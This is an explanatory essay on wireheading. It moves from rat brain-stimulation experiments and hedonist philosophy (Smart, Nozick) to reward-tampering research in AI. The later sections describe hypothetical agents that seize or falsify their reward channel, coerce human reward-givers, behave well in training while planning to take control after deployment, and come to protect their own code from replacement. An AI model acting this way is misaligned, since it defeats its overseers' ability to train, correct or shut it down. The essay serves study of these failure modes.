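# Wireheading: can a reward signal stand in for the goal it represents?

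## Reward signals and what wireheading means

Wireheading means raising a satisfaction or reward signal by acting on the channel that carries it, instead of achieving what the signal should track. The idea goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains, and the word comes from science fiction about people who do something similar. Computer scientists now also use the word for a failure in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a number that scores its performance. If the system can access the source of that number, raising the number directly may be easier than doing the task.

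People disagree about what wireheading implies. Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, so for them a pleasure signal does not represent some further goal. Some AI researchers expect any sufficiently capable reward maximiser to seize control of its reward. Others answer that reward trains a system without becoming its goal, or that engineers can build agents whose goals concern the world rather than the signal.

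### The reinforcement-learning loop

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, separates the learner, called the agent, from everything it interacts with, called the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a description of the new state. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy, which training adjusts. The aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as one game or one trip through a maze. When the interaction has no natural end, later rewards usually count for less, which keeps the sum finite.

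One example in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is the battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back to the charger. The reward is +1 for each can and −3 each time the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot. A run with five cans and one rescue therefore has a return of 2. A policy for this robot can be as short as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low".

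Those numbers are the robot's only information about what its job is. Sutton and Barto accept this as a general principle, the "reward hypothesis", which says that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a number that the agent receives. They also warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

### Where the reward comes from

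Sutton and Barto count as environment anything that the agent cannot change at will, so even the can robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment. They also place the reward outside the agent, although they grant that real animals and robots presumably compute it inside their own bodies. They do so because the reward computation defines the task and so "must be beyond [the agent's] ability to change arbitrarily". The agent may know exactly how the computation works, but it cannot alter it.

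A mathematical model can reasonably stipulate that the agent cannot interfere with its reward, but a real system has no such guarantee. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, point out that even a board game's score has to be computed by something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with it. If a person gives the reward, that person is part of the mechanism too, and the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm them. Tampering is also possible in purely simulated worlds. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves in the game. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, list this as a "partially real" example, since a capable agent could use the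 bug to set its own score.

The reward reaches the learning algorithm through a channel that includes the sensors, the program that turns their readings into a number, the place that stores the number, and any human who gives feedback. People often use "the reward" to mean any of three things: the designer's objective, the reward function or the reward signal. For the can robot, the objective is an office whose empty cans end up in the recycling. The reward function is the rule that serves this objective, perhaps a program that adds 1 whenever a sensor in the bin registers a can. The reward signal is the 1 that the learning algorithm then receives. If the designer writes a rule that counts the wrong thing, the function fails the objective. Even when the rule is perfect, the signal can be worthless if something interferes with the sensor, the program or the stored number.

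Everitt and colleagues put the gap into symbols. They separate the observed reward, which the agent actually receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task that the designer has in mind:

observed reward at time t = R(S_t ; Θ_t)

intended reward at time t = R(S_t ; Θ*)

S_t is the state of the world at time t, Θ_t is the set of reward function settings in force at that time, and Θ* is the set the designer intends. A standard agent maximises the observed reward, which serves the designer as long as Θ_t and Θ* agree. Once they differ, the observed reward may rise while the intended reward stays the same or falls.

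### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues work through their arguments on a gridworld, a small simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The board holds rocks, diamonds and a marked goal area, and the agent pushes a rock or a diamond by walking into it. At every step the reward is:

R_t = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area)

An agent that pushes one diamond into the goal area and leaves it there for ten steps receives a total reward of 10. If it then lets a rock slide into the area, it receives no reward for each further step. In this basic version, the agent cannot change the reward formula, as the textbook requires, and can raise its reward only by moving objects.

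A modified board brings the formula within reach by giving it two adjustable weights:

R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each weight has its own square and flips between +1 and −1 when the agent stands on that square. The board also has a user, and visiting the user sets the weights to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The game starts with the weights wrong, so the agent is rewarded for rocks and not for diamonds. The designer hopes the agent will visit the user, receive the correction and collect diamonds. An optimal standard agent instead sets both weights to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it receives a reward of 2 per step, while the intended reward is 0.

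In another version, the reward formula stays fixed, but the agent can tamper with the view that the formula uses. The agent and the reward function share a view of only four squares, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to the view. The fakes move with the agent, and Everitt and colleagues compare them to little pictures that the agent tapes to its camera lens. The agent gets the highest observed reward by filling the view with fakes and then walking to the goal area, without having to move any real diamonds.

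### How the word reached AI

James Olds and Peter Milner published their experiments on the rats in 1954. The American science-fiction writer Larry Niven later imagined such electrodes in humans. His *Death by Ecstasy* opens with the discovery of a man who has starved to death. He is grinning in an armchair, and a cord runs from a small cylinder in the top of his head to a wall socket. According to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), the story first appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 under the title "The Organleggers". Niven calls the implant a "droud", and the opening pages describe its user as a "current addict". In Known Space, the fictional universe that many of Niven's stories share, such people are called "wireheads".

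Accounts differ somewhat on how the term got from there into computer science. Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020) says AI researchers borrowed it from Niven, though it confuses the implant with the "tasp", a device in the same stories that stimulates the brain from a distance. Researchers often leave out the fiction. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) and *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) both trace the term directly to the rat experiments. The idea does come from those experiments, but the name evokes Niven's addict who starves in bliss, and people can easily carry that image over to a program that adds up numbers.

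### Wireheading, tampering, gaming and hacking

An AI system learning to play a boat-racing game found a spot on the course where it could collect a reward repeatedly, so it circled there instead of heading for the finish line. The game's score counter worked as its programmers had built it, but the score they had chosen did not require finishing the race. This is an example of specification gaming, in which a system earns reward through an unintended solution while the reward channel works as built.

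Majha and colleagues contrast the boat with an imagined cleaning agent that earns more reward the less dirt it observes. If the agent stores this reward in its memory and can inspect and modify itself, it might wirehead by finding the memory address and writing in the highest possible value. A better definition of dirt would not prevent this, because the agent no longer needs the definition to get its reward.

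Not everyone distinguishes "wireheading" from "reward hacking". The Next Web (2021) reported that some AI researchers use "wireheading" for behaviour like the boat's, though "reward hacking" is the more common umbrella term. Amodei and colleagues describe reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading that includes any easy solution that formally maximises the objective while perverting the designer's intent. They keep "wireheading" for cases in which the agent physically replaces the objective function. Africa and Ting also treat wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, and explain why the difference matters in practice. The remedy for ordinary reward hacking is a better-specified reward, whereas wireheading calls for a system that cannot gain control of its reward signal. Their definitions are not quite consistent, because they describe reward hacking as exploiting a function that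 correctly measures what its designers built it to measure, which excludes interference with the measurement. Wireheading is a subset of reward hacking only in the wide sense that Amodei and colleagues gave the term.

Everitt and colleagues prefer the term "reward tampering", meaning improper influence on the reward process itself, and they split it in two. An agent can tamper with the reward function, as when it designs its own software update and installs a version that always pays the maximum. Or it can tamper with the function's input, like a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. A forum post, *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, cuts finer still and reserves "wireheading" for interference with the number on its way into the learning algorithm. The same four acts therefore go by different names:

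| What the agent does | Everitt and colleagues | *Clarifying wireheading terminology* | Majha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for stray points in a boat race | Gaming, not tampering | Specification gaming | Specification gaming |
| Tapes a picture over its camera | Input tampering | Input tampering | Wireheading |
| Rewrites the reward program | Reward-function tampering | Reward-function tampering | Wireheading |
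| Overwrites the stored reward number | Reward-function tampering | Wireheading | Wireheading |

In the broad sense, wireheading covers the last three rows. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* offers a rough test for the boundary, which is whether the agent cares about the real world at all. A gaming agent does, though in the wrong way, and the other agents do not.

Putting a picture over the camera is hard to classify. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from tampering, yet they concede that input tampering is a kind of gaming, in which a doctored input fools the reward function. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, and the agent has changed only the relation between the image and the things that matter for the task. That relation also changes, harmlessly, every time a robot turns its head. They therefore count a change as tampering only when it goes beyond the "intended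 range of variation", which makes the definition depend on the designer's intentions. Those intentions also determine whether stepping on the squares that flip the weights is tampering. Mathematically, these squares are like any others, and stepping on them is tampering only because somebody has decided that they represent the reward function and that the agent should keep off them. An observer who knew every move the agent made, but not what the designer wanted, could not tell wireheading from good play.

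Majha and colleagues try to avoid this problem by sorting cases according to what the agent alters. They find six possible targets: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation, the process that produces observations, the agent's belief about the world, and the procedure that updates the belief. Which of these are worth altering depends on how the system is designed. An agent gains by falsifying its observations if reward depends on them, but not if reward depends directly on the state of the world. A designer who makes reward depend on beliefs instead may give the agent a reason to corrupt its beliefs. Majha and colleagues count altering any of the six targets as wireheading, and they acknowledge the odd consequence that an agent that repaired a faulty reward function would be wireheading too.

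They also conjecture that all misalignment, meaning any conflict between an agent's goals and its designer's, is either wireheading or specification gaming. That can hold only for agents that pursue reward. A system that picked up some other goal during training would be misaligned without doing either.

The current in the rat's brain and the number a learning program receives are both called reward, and both strengthen the behaviour that produced them. This does not by itself show that the program seeks its number as Niven's addict seeks the current. A reward is only a proxy when someone uses it in place of an objective because the two usually move together. Winning is very nearly all that anyone wants from a chess program, so a reward of 1 for a win leaves little out. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that a cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so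 rewards it for the amount of bleach it uses. The robot can earn that reward by pouring the bleach down the drain.

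## Smart's electrode operator and the hedonist view

Hedonists hold that pleasure is the goal itself, not a proxy for it. Food, friends and finished work are good because of the pleasure they bring, so a person who could have the same pleasure without them would lose nothing of value. On this view, Niven's current addict was wrong only to starve, because starving cut the pleasure short.

"Hedonism" can mean several different claims, and Feldblyum (2024), in *Classic Hedonism Reconsidered*, distinguishes three. Classic hedonism concerns what is intrinsically good (good in itself, rather than for what it leads to), prudential hedonism concerns what makes a life good for the person living it, and hedonistic utilitarianism concerns which acts are right. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, describes the usual view that the best life for a person is the one with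 the most pleasure after subtracting the pain. The source of the pleasure doesn't matter. Pleasure from sensual delight and from ascetic meditation both count, so it seems that pleasure from an electric current must count too.

### An evening at the switch

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart followed this thought to its end in his half of *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973). He was defending act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right or wrong only because of how good or bad its consequences are. Someone can accept that and still wonder what makes consequences good, and earlier utilitarians disagreed about it. Jeremy Bentham counted only pleasure, so that, for equal amounts of it, the children's game of pushpin was as good as poetry. John Stuart Mill thought some pleasures higher than others. G. E. Moore thought that some states of mind, such as acquiring knowledge, have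 a value that does not depend on their being pleasant. Smart offers a rough formula for the difference between Mill and Moore, in which x is the pleasantness of an experience and y and z are its other good qualities:

Mill: value = x × y × z

Moore: value = (x + 1) × y × z

An experience with no pleasantness (x = 0) has no value on Mill's formula but may have some on Moore's. In the same notation, Bentham's formula would be just x.

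Smart thinks these people would rarely disagree about what to do in ordinary life. Poetry and mathematics are "fecund", Bentham's word for pleasures that lead to further pleasures, while too much food or drink leads to ill health. So even a strict hedonist running a school would want the boys to prefer mathematics to marbles. To separate Bentham's view from Mill's, Smart needed a pleasure that was intense and brutish but harmless, and he found one in Olds and Milner's experiments on rats. He imagines the "voluptuary of the future", a bald man with several electrodes sticking out of his skull, one for the pleasure of sex, one for eating, and one for drinking. He asks whether all our ethical planning should lead to a few hours' work a week and long hours at a switch, and his reaction is "Surely not". He adds that one can't help wanting to say that "men were made for higher things", even knowing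 that evolution did not make them for anything.

A hedonist might try to object to the electrodes by arguing that their pleasure is infecund, meaning that it does not lead to other pleasures. Many sensual pleasures spoil later ones, and a man who enjoyed the switch enough might neglect everything else. If everybody did so, the human race could die out. Smart doubts that electrical pleasure would wear a person down as ordinary excess does, because the current almost literally short-circuits the body's machinery and causes, for example, no excessive secretion of hormones. But his argument does not depend on physiology, because he simply supposes that the man does his full share of work in the office or factory, comes home to a few contented hours with his electrodes, and suffers no bad after-effects. The pleasure is so great and so easy to repeat that its failure to lead to other pleasures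 no longer matters. Smart also supposes that medicine, engineering and agriculture have advanced so far that most people can spend most of their time this way without hunger, disease or squalor. He concludes that a pure hedonist would have to call this the society we have been striving for.

The stipulations rule out every objection a hedonist could make about pleasure or pain, so anyone who still objects must think that something besides the amount of pleasure matters.

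### Would he be happy?

Smart has no doubt that the electrode operator is contented and enjoying himself. He borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's account of enjoyment, in which enjoying yourself means doing what you want to do and not wanting to do anything else. The operator fits that description perfectly. Yet many people hesitate to call him happy, and Smart thinks he can explain why.

Once we had electrodes, we might be entirely satisfied and unwilling to trade places with anybody. But now we have other ambitions, such as finishing a book or winning a place in a cricket team. If somebody told us that we had to become electrode operators tomorrow, we would be dismayed, even knowing that we would then be content. Smart finds nothing odd in this, because people also commonly want something now and later wish they had not got it. He once hung in a cable car above a chasm, wishing he had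 never boarded it. He had known when he bought the ticket that he would feel that way, yet he would have been annoyed if the seller had refused him. Similarly, a man runs for a bus to reach the dentist on time, and minutes later, under the drill, wishes he had missed it.

Smart then turns this into a claim about the word "happy". The word is mostly descriptive, since a man who is in constant pain or hardly ever enjoys himself cannot be happy, whatever others think of him. But it also expresses approval. To call someone happy, a speaker must be content at the prospect of that person being in that state, and of being in it too if the chance arose. We accept that the operator is enjoying himself, but we don't call him happy because we do not want his life.

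This explains the reluctance but does not settle whether we ought to give it up, and neither do the examples. In the dentist example, most of us side with the man who ran for the bus over the man under the drill, which suggests trusting the earlier self. But the drill stops after a few minutes, whereas the operator never comes to regret his electrodes, and Smart gives no rule for deciding between a lifetime of later contentment and the dismay that came before it.

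Smart says "surely not" to the society of electrode operators, and he suspects that most of his readers have an intrinsic preference for complex and intellectual pleasures. But he does not think he has refuted the hedonist. He assumes throughout that basic moral principles express attitudes and are not facts that anyone could prove, and he says openly that he cannot prove utilitarianism itself. Two utilitarians could therefore agree about everything in the operator's life and still recommend very different policies, with only "an ultimate difference in attitude" dividing them. Smart thinks this difference matters little in practice for the decisions people face at present, but he concedes that the usual hedonist defence of poetry, that it leads to more pleasure later, might fail in "a world made safe for electrode operators".

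Smart also disagrees with Moore. He imagines a universe whose only inhabitant falsely believes that other people exist and are in agony, and is delighted by the thought. Smart prefers this universe to one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief and grieves over it, because the deluded sadist is happy and has nobody to harm. He therefore gives weight even to very ugly pleasures, while leaving people free to value some kinds of pleasure above others.

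### From the electrodes to the experience machine

The British statistician I. J. Good used the same rats for a reductio ad absurdum of hedonism, an argument that refutes a view by drawing an absurd conclusion from it. Such an argument begins like Smart's, with the claim that if pleasure is the only good, a life at the switch could be the best life there is. To refute hedonism, it must also assume that this conclusion is absurd, and a determined hedonist can reject that premise. On Smart's diagnosis, the feeling of absurdity may only reflect what people without electrodes happen to want.

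Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, proposed a different device in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In the original passage, which Rowland (2017) quotes in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, "superduper neuropsychologists" stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while you float in a tank. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life. In the 1974 version, the user came out every two years. But in his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, the choice is for the rest of your life, trustworthy beings from another galaxy run the machines, everyone else may have one too, and once inside you forget that you chose it. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel "from the inside".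 The philosopher Dan Weijers later listed twenty-eight scholars who had written that the machine refutes hedonism or any theory on which only mental states make a life go well.

Smart's electrodes and Nozick's experience machine test different claims, though people often treat them as one thought experiment. Smart's operator gets only pleasure. He knows that he is sitting at home with electrodes in his head, he goes to work in the morning, and he has no false beliefs about what he has achieved. Nozick's user gets an entire false life, with a novel that nobody wrote and a friend who does not exist. Somebody who objects to deception therefore has a strong complaint against the machine but hardly any against the electrodes. Mill's complaint applies mainly to the electrodes. He could call the operator's pleasures low, but the machine can supply the experience of composing a sonnet or doing philosophy,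 and he ranked those pleasures highest. A hedonist has to defend both devices because both give the person pleasure.

### Where the wish for reality comes from

Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, finds a gap in Nozick's reasoning. Our refusal of the machine shows that something other than experience matters to us, in the sense that we care about it. Nozick concludes that it also matters in the sense that having it makes our lives go better. But people can care about things that do them no good. Silverstein imagines a world in which tobacco companies have added a chemical to cigarettes that makes almost everybody crave them for their own sake. The smokers don't enjoy smoking, and they turn down a cure. Nearly everyone there wants cigarettes more than anything, yet it is hard to believe that cigarettes make anyone's life better.

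People may also dislike the machine for reasons unconnected with their own well-being. A life in a tank may be ugly, or waste human abilities, and still go well for the person living it. Nozick removed one such reason, the need to stay outside and help others, by letting everybody else plug in too. Silverstein doubts that any change to the story could remove the rest. But the philosopher James Griffin insists that he would choose reality because it would make his own life better.

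Silverstein explains the near-universal refusal with an account of desire borrowed from Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. People come to want whatever has made them happy, and after enough repetition they want it for itself. A student who takes up philosophy for enjoyment may later continue for some time without enjoying it. Deception nearly always ends in suffering, so people learn in the same way to want the truth. They also learn not to chase pleasure directly, because those who do tend to get less of it, which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the paradox of hedonism. The machine is one of the rare cases where chasing pleasure works, but someone with this history will recoil from it even if it would be good for them. The explanation fits Smart's operator at least as well, because he does nothing in the evening except pursue pleasure directly.

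The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein's argument depends on psychological hedonism, the theory that people's motives aim only at pleasure, and that refusing the machine is itself a counterexample to that theory. This is not quite fair to Silverstein, who claims that desires come from pleasure, not that they aim at it. His argument also requires only that pleasure be a large part of their origin. His bolder conclusion, that happiness is probably the only thing good for us because all our desires lead back to it, is harder to accept. He has just shown at length that desires are poor evidence of what is good for us, and it is not clear why their common origin should be better evidence. Smart also offers a rival account of that origin, suggesting that humans like intelligence and complexity because intelligence kept the species alive. Silverstein has weakened Nozick's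 argument, but he has given hedonism little positive support.

### Asking people

Nozick only guessed what people would choose in his 1974 scenario. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put it to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. About a third of those 66 gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as the machine breaking down. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr had imagined the scenario incorrectly in some way, compared with 39% of the laypeople.

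A larger worry is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates it with students who were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. Only about 10% swapped when offered the chance. Plugging into the machine means giving up the life you have, so the bias could make people refuse even if they cared only about experience.

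To check this, Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, reversed the story. He asked undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a computer program and that they could now unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose reality when told nothing about it, 13% when told their real self was an inmate of a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told it was a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13%, without mentioning the prison, which makes the reversal look far more dramatic than it was. Nearly everyone should have stayed in the machine if people cared only about keeping what they had, or left if they cared only about reality, but in the first and third versions about half did each. Each group had only 24 students, so one student moves the result by about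 four percentage points, and De Brigard did not test Nozick's original on the same people for comparison.

Leaving the machine also means losing everybody you know. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) later surveyed 140 American adults about a machine life that was more enjoyable and more varied, and 42% said that entering it would be best for them. He then told another 101 people that their friends and relatives had all gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach in reality, and 68% of this group would enter. Much of what people value in reality seems to be the company of people they know. The result is consistent with both hedonism and its critics' views, though, because a world without friends is both less pleasant and poorer in real friendship.

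In his earlier survey, Weijers had tried to eliminate the status quo as a factor. Students advised a stranger named Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it and had enjoyed that half much more. About 55% told him to choose the machine, about 40 points more than in Nozick's version, but the largest part of the increase, 16 points, came from rewriting the story to reduce irrelevant factors. Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12 points, and giving Boris his divided past added another 12. De Brigard, who returned to the subject in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), cites aversion to risk alongside status quo bias.

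Rowland pointed out that someone can advise Boris to take the machine without being a hedonist. They may think that reality is good for Boris but that a great deal of extra pleasure is better. De Brigard's students answered somewhat like this, since far more of them chose to leave the machine for a life in Monaco than for one in prison. Rowland therefore repeated the survey with a machine life exactly as happy as the real one, and 73 of 81 people said that Boris should choose reality. A consistent hedonist would consider the two lives equally good, but the survey did not offer that answer. Rowland replies that participants also explained their choices, and that only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

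Hedonists can also resist the result in another way. When both options offer equal pleasure, choosing reality sacrifices none, so anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose it. Buscicchi calls this the "freebie problem". If he is right, the 73 answers may show only that people are not completely certain of hedonism. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, goes further and argues that the machine cases do not draw out intuitions about well-being at all.

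The surveys have made it hard to claim that nearly everyone rejects a life of artificial pleasure. They have not made hedonism more likely to be true, as Weijers accepts, since the theory faces other objections. None of them included a question about Smart's operator. The closest was Hindriks and Douven (2018), who offered people a pill instead of the machine. Much like the electrodes, the pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. Some of that increase may be because people are used to taking pills, and fewer might have accepted electrodes that required surgery.

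### Other theories of the good life

Philosophers who reject hedonism usually hold either a desire-satisfaction theory or an objective-list theory, and neither gives a simple verdict on the operator.

On a desire-satisfaction theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires actually come true, and don't just seem to. Nozick's user fares badly if she wanted to write a novel, because she hasn't written one. The operator wants a sensation and gets it. If Ryle is right about enjoyment, he also wants nothing else, so by his present desires he could hardly be doing better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when a person's desires concern only mental states, the theory gives the same answers as one that counts only mental states. A desire theorist who dislikes that outcome can appeal to what the man wanted before the operation, such as the book or the place in the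 cricket team. But then the theorist needs a reason to let old desires overrule new ones, which is the problem Smart left open with his cable car example.

An objective-list theorist holds that certain things, perhaps knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Pleasure may be on the list too, in which case the operator's life must be judged by how the goods combine. If they multiply, as in Smart's formulas for Mill and Moore, an evening at the switch with no intellectual quality (y = 0) is worth nothing, however much pleasure (x) it brings. If they add up, the evening is worth its pleasure, and the man can still gain achievement and friendship during his working day. He might even be better off than a neighbour who spends the same evenings bored. An additive list gives much stronger grounds for objecting to Smart's later picture, in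 which most people spend most of their time at the switch and largely miss out on the other goods.

Hedonists ask why something that never affects a person's experience should make that person worse off, a challenge Silverstein takes from D. W. Haslett. Their critics can answer with Smart's observation that if only contentment counted, we ought to have fewer humans and many more placid sheep, and perhaps then replace the sheep with fish and the fish with beetles. Smart allows that pleasure may be something more positive than contentment, which would rule out replacing people with stones but not with dogs, because a dog may want to find a rat as intensely as a philosopher wants to solve the mysteries of the universe.

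## The view that a reward maximiser will seize its reward channel

Smart had to imagine a man who, for a few hours each evening, wanted only what his electrodes gave him. Computer scientists can define such an agent, because they choose what it maximises. If it maximises only its reward signal, it has no further goal for that signal to represent. Once it understands how reward reaches it, taking over the reward channel is a very good way to maximise reward.

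*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a button that programmers press whenever an agent does something they like. They hope the agent will use its intelligence to work out what pleases them. But the agent can get more reward by controlling the button than by pleasing the programmers, so it will try to take control. It may behave well throughout training while planning to seize the button after deployment. Building the button into the agent, with a second intelligent program to press it, does not remove the agent's motive to control it.

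### AIXI

The agent in the button example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a definition that fits on one line. Slightly abbreviated, it is:

a_k = argmax Σ … max Σ [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a_k is the action the agent takes at step k. To choose it, AIXI considers every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to its last step, m. The square bracket contains the sum of the rewards in one such sequence. The final sum gives the sequence its weight by adding up contributions from every computer program q that would respond to those actions with exactly those observations and rewards. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q). A program ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much, so AIXI favours simple explanations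 of what it has seen. The alternating "max" and "Σ" mean that AIXI averages over what the world might do next and assumes it will choose the best action at each later step.

AIXI's whole goal is in the square bracket, which contains only the rewards it receives. Winning a chess game or cleaning an office can affect its choices only by changing those rewards.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when we average over all computable environments and give simpler ones more weight, though other agents may do better in particular environments. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it to study what the best possible reward maximiser would do. They also study variants such as AIμ, which knows from the start which environment it is in and so has nothing to learn.

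### The delusion box

In its original form, AIXI is outside its environment and cannot interfere with its own inputs. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) drops that assumption by adding a "delusion box", a program that sits between the world and the agent and can change any observation, including the reward, before the agent receives it. At each step the agent chooses both an ordinary action in the world and the code that the box will run. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be sufficiently confident, for the purposes of their argument, that the box exists.

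They asked which kinds of agent would use it. All four of their agents plan as AIXI does and differ only in what they maximise and how they weight the future.

The reward agent maximises the reward in its observations, a number between 0 and 1. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Whether it does so depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let P be that probability, and let r be the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau compare two bounds:

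value of using the box > P × 1

value of not using it < P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r)

The agent must prefer the box once the first bound reaches the second, and rearranging P > 1 − P(1 − r) gives:

P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box once it is about 67% sure that the box exists (1/1.5). If it expects 0.9, the threshold rises to about 91% (1/1.1).

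These thresholds are conservative because both bounds favour honesty. The first gives no reward to an agent that tries to use a box that isn't there, and the second gives the maximum reward at every step to an honest agent in a world without a box. If honest work instead yields a reward of r in either world, the threshold drops to P > r, or 50% and 90% in the two examples. If a failed attempt also loses no reward, any chance that the box exists is enough for the agent to try it. Ring and Orseau therefore say only that the agent will use the box no later than the point their formula gives.

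Rewarding the agent more for honest work raises the threshold for P, but the threshold stays below 1 unless honest work already earns the maximum reward. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that exploration can bring P as close to 1 as the argument requires. Hibbard adds that the argument would work with any prior beliefs, not just AIXI's preference for short programs.

Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward does not keep it from using the box, at least in the form that Ring and Orseau consider. Their goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose the real goal takes ten steps to reach, but a run of three observations is enough to make it look achieved. The box saves seven steps, and by Ring and Orseau's formula the agent will use it once P exceeds 2^(3−10), which is 1/128, or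 less than 1%. This happens because the agent's utility function depends only on observations, which the box can supply.

The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes errors in the real world because the world is complicated, but it can program the box to produce a sequence it already knows. It also makes fewer mistakes in learning that its world contains a box than in learning exactly which world it is in, so it will switch to the box before it understands the real world.

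Only the knowledge-seeking agent resists the box. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, so it learns most from observations it did not expect. The box runs code that the agent wrote, so the agent can learn little from its output beyond the fact that the box exists. To learn more, it has to let the real observations through. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the most suitable design for general AI.

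Ring and Orseau's result about the knowledge seeker is weaker than their others, because they argue only that its optimal version will not use the delusion box consistently. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), such an agent may prefer the real world if the box cannot produce truly random output and the agent cannot already predict its environment. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) tested small knowledge-seeking agents in simulated mazes. Those that sought unpredictable observations, as Ring and Orseau's does, became "hooked on noise" and stopped exploring, while an agent that measured how much it was learning explored normally. A source of random noise can evidently have the same effect on some knowledge seekers as the delusion box has on the other agents. Even without this flaw, an agent that only gathers knowledge would not necessarily do anything its designers wanted.

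### Wireheading in a maze

AIXIjs, which Aslanides wrote for these tests, runs scaled-down relatives of AIXI in a web browser. In its wireheading demonstration, an agent searches a maze for a dispenser of reward. The maze also contains a blue square that lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest whole number JavaScript can safely handle, about 10^16. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches for the dispenser until the blue square is within six steps, then goes straight to the square. After that, every action brings the same enormous reward, and the agent does nothing useful again.

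Majha and colleagues later added three variants of the blue square. One alters the reward function, one alters the observations, and one alters the process that produces the observations. They used boards from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 squares. The agents sometimes failed to use these variants because they had limited computing power, but they used them consistently when their planning horizon was long enough.

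The demonstrations confirm that a planner that maximises its observed reward will wirehead when it can foresee the result, but they are not evidence that an agent would discover the possibility unaided. Majha and colleagues told the agent where everything except the dispenser was, and it went to the blue square because its planning predicted the reward. The reward of 10^16 also made the decision very easy.

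### From reward to survival

The agent in the maze becomes idle because nothing there can take its reward away. Ring and Orseau's second result concerns agents that have something to lose. Ring and Orseau move the agent's program into the environment, where both the agent and the environment can rewrite it. An imaginary, infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever program is stored there. The agent can now "die", meaning that its code may be replaced.

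For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which scores 1 at every step at which its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. It has no other goal. They argue that the best possible reward agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like it. The argument has two steps:

- If the original code is in place, the optimal agent will have set the box to show a reward of 1.
- If something has replaced the code, the reward is 0.

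The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the two agents are maximising the same thing.

Ring and Orseau's result depends on some special conditions. The agent's code can be only one of two programs, the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. The box can alter the reward while letting other information about the world through. The result covers only the optimal, non-learning agent, which already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to behave similarly and, in the limit, identically.

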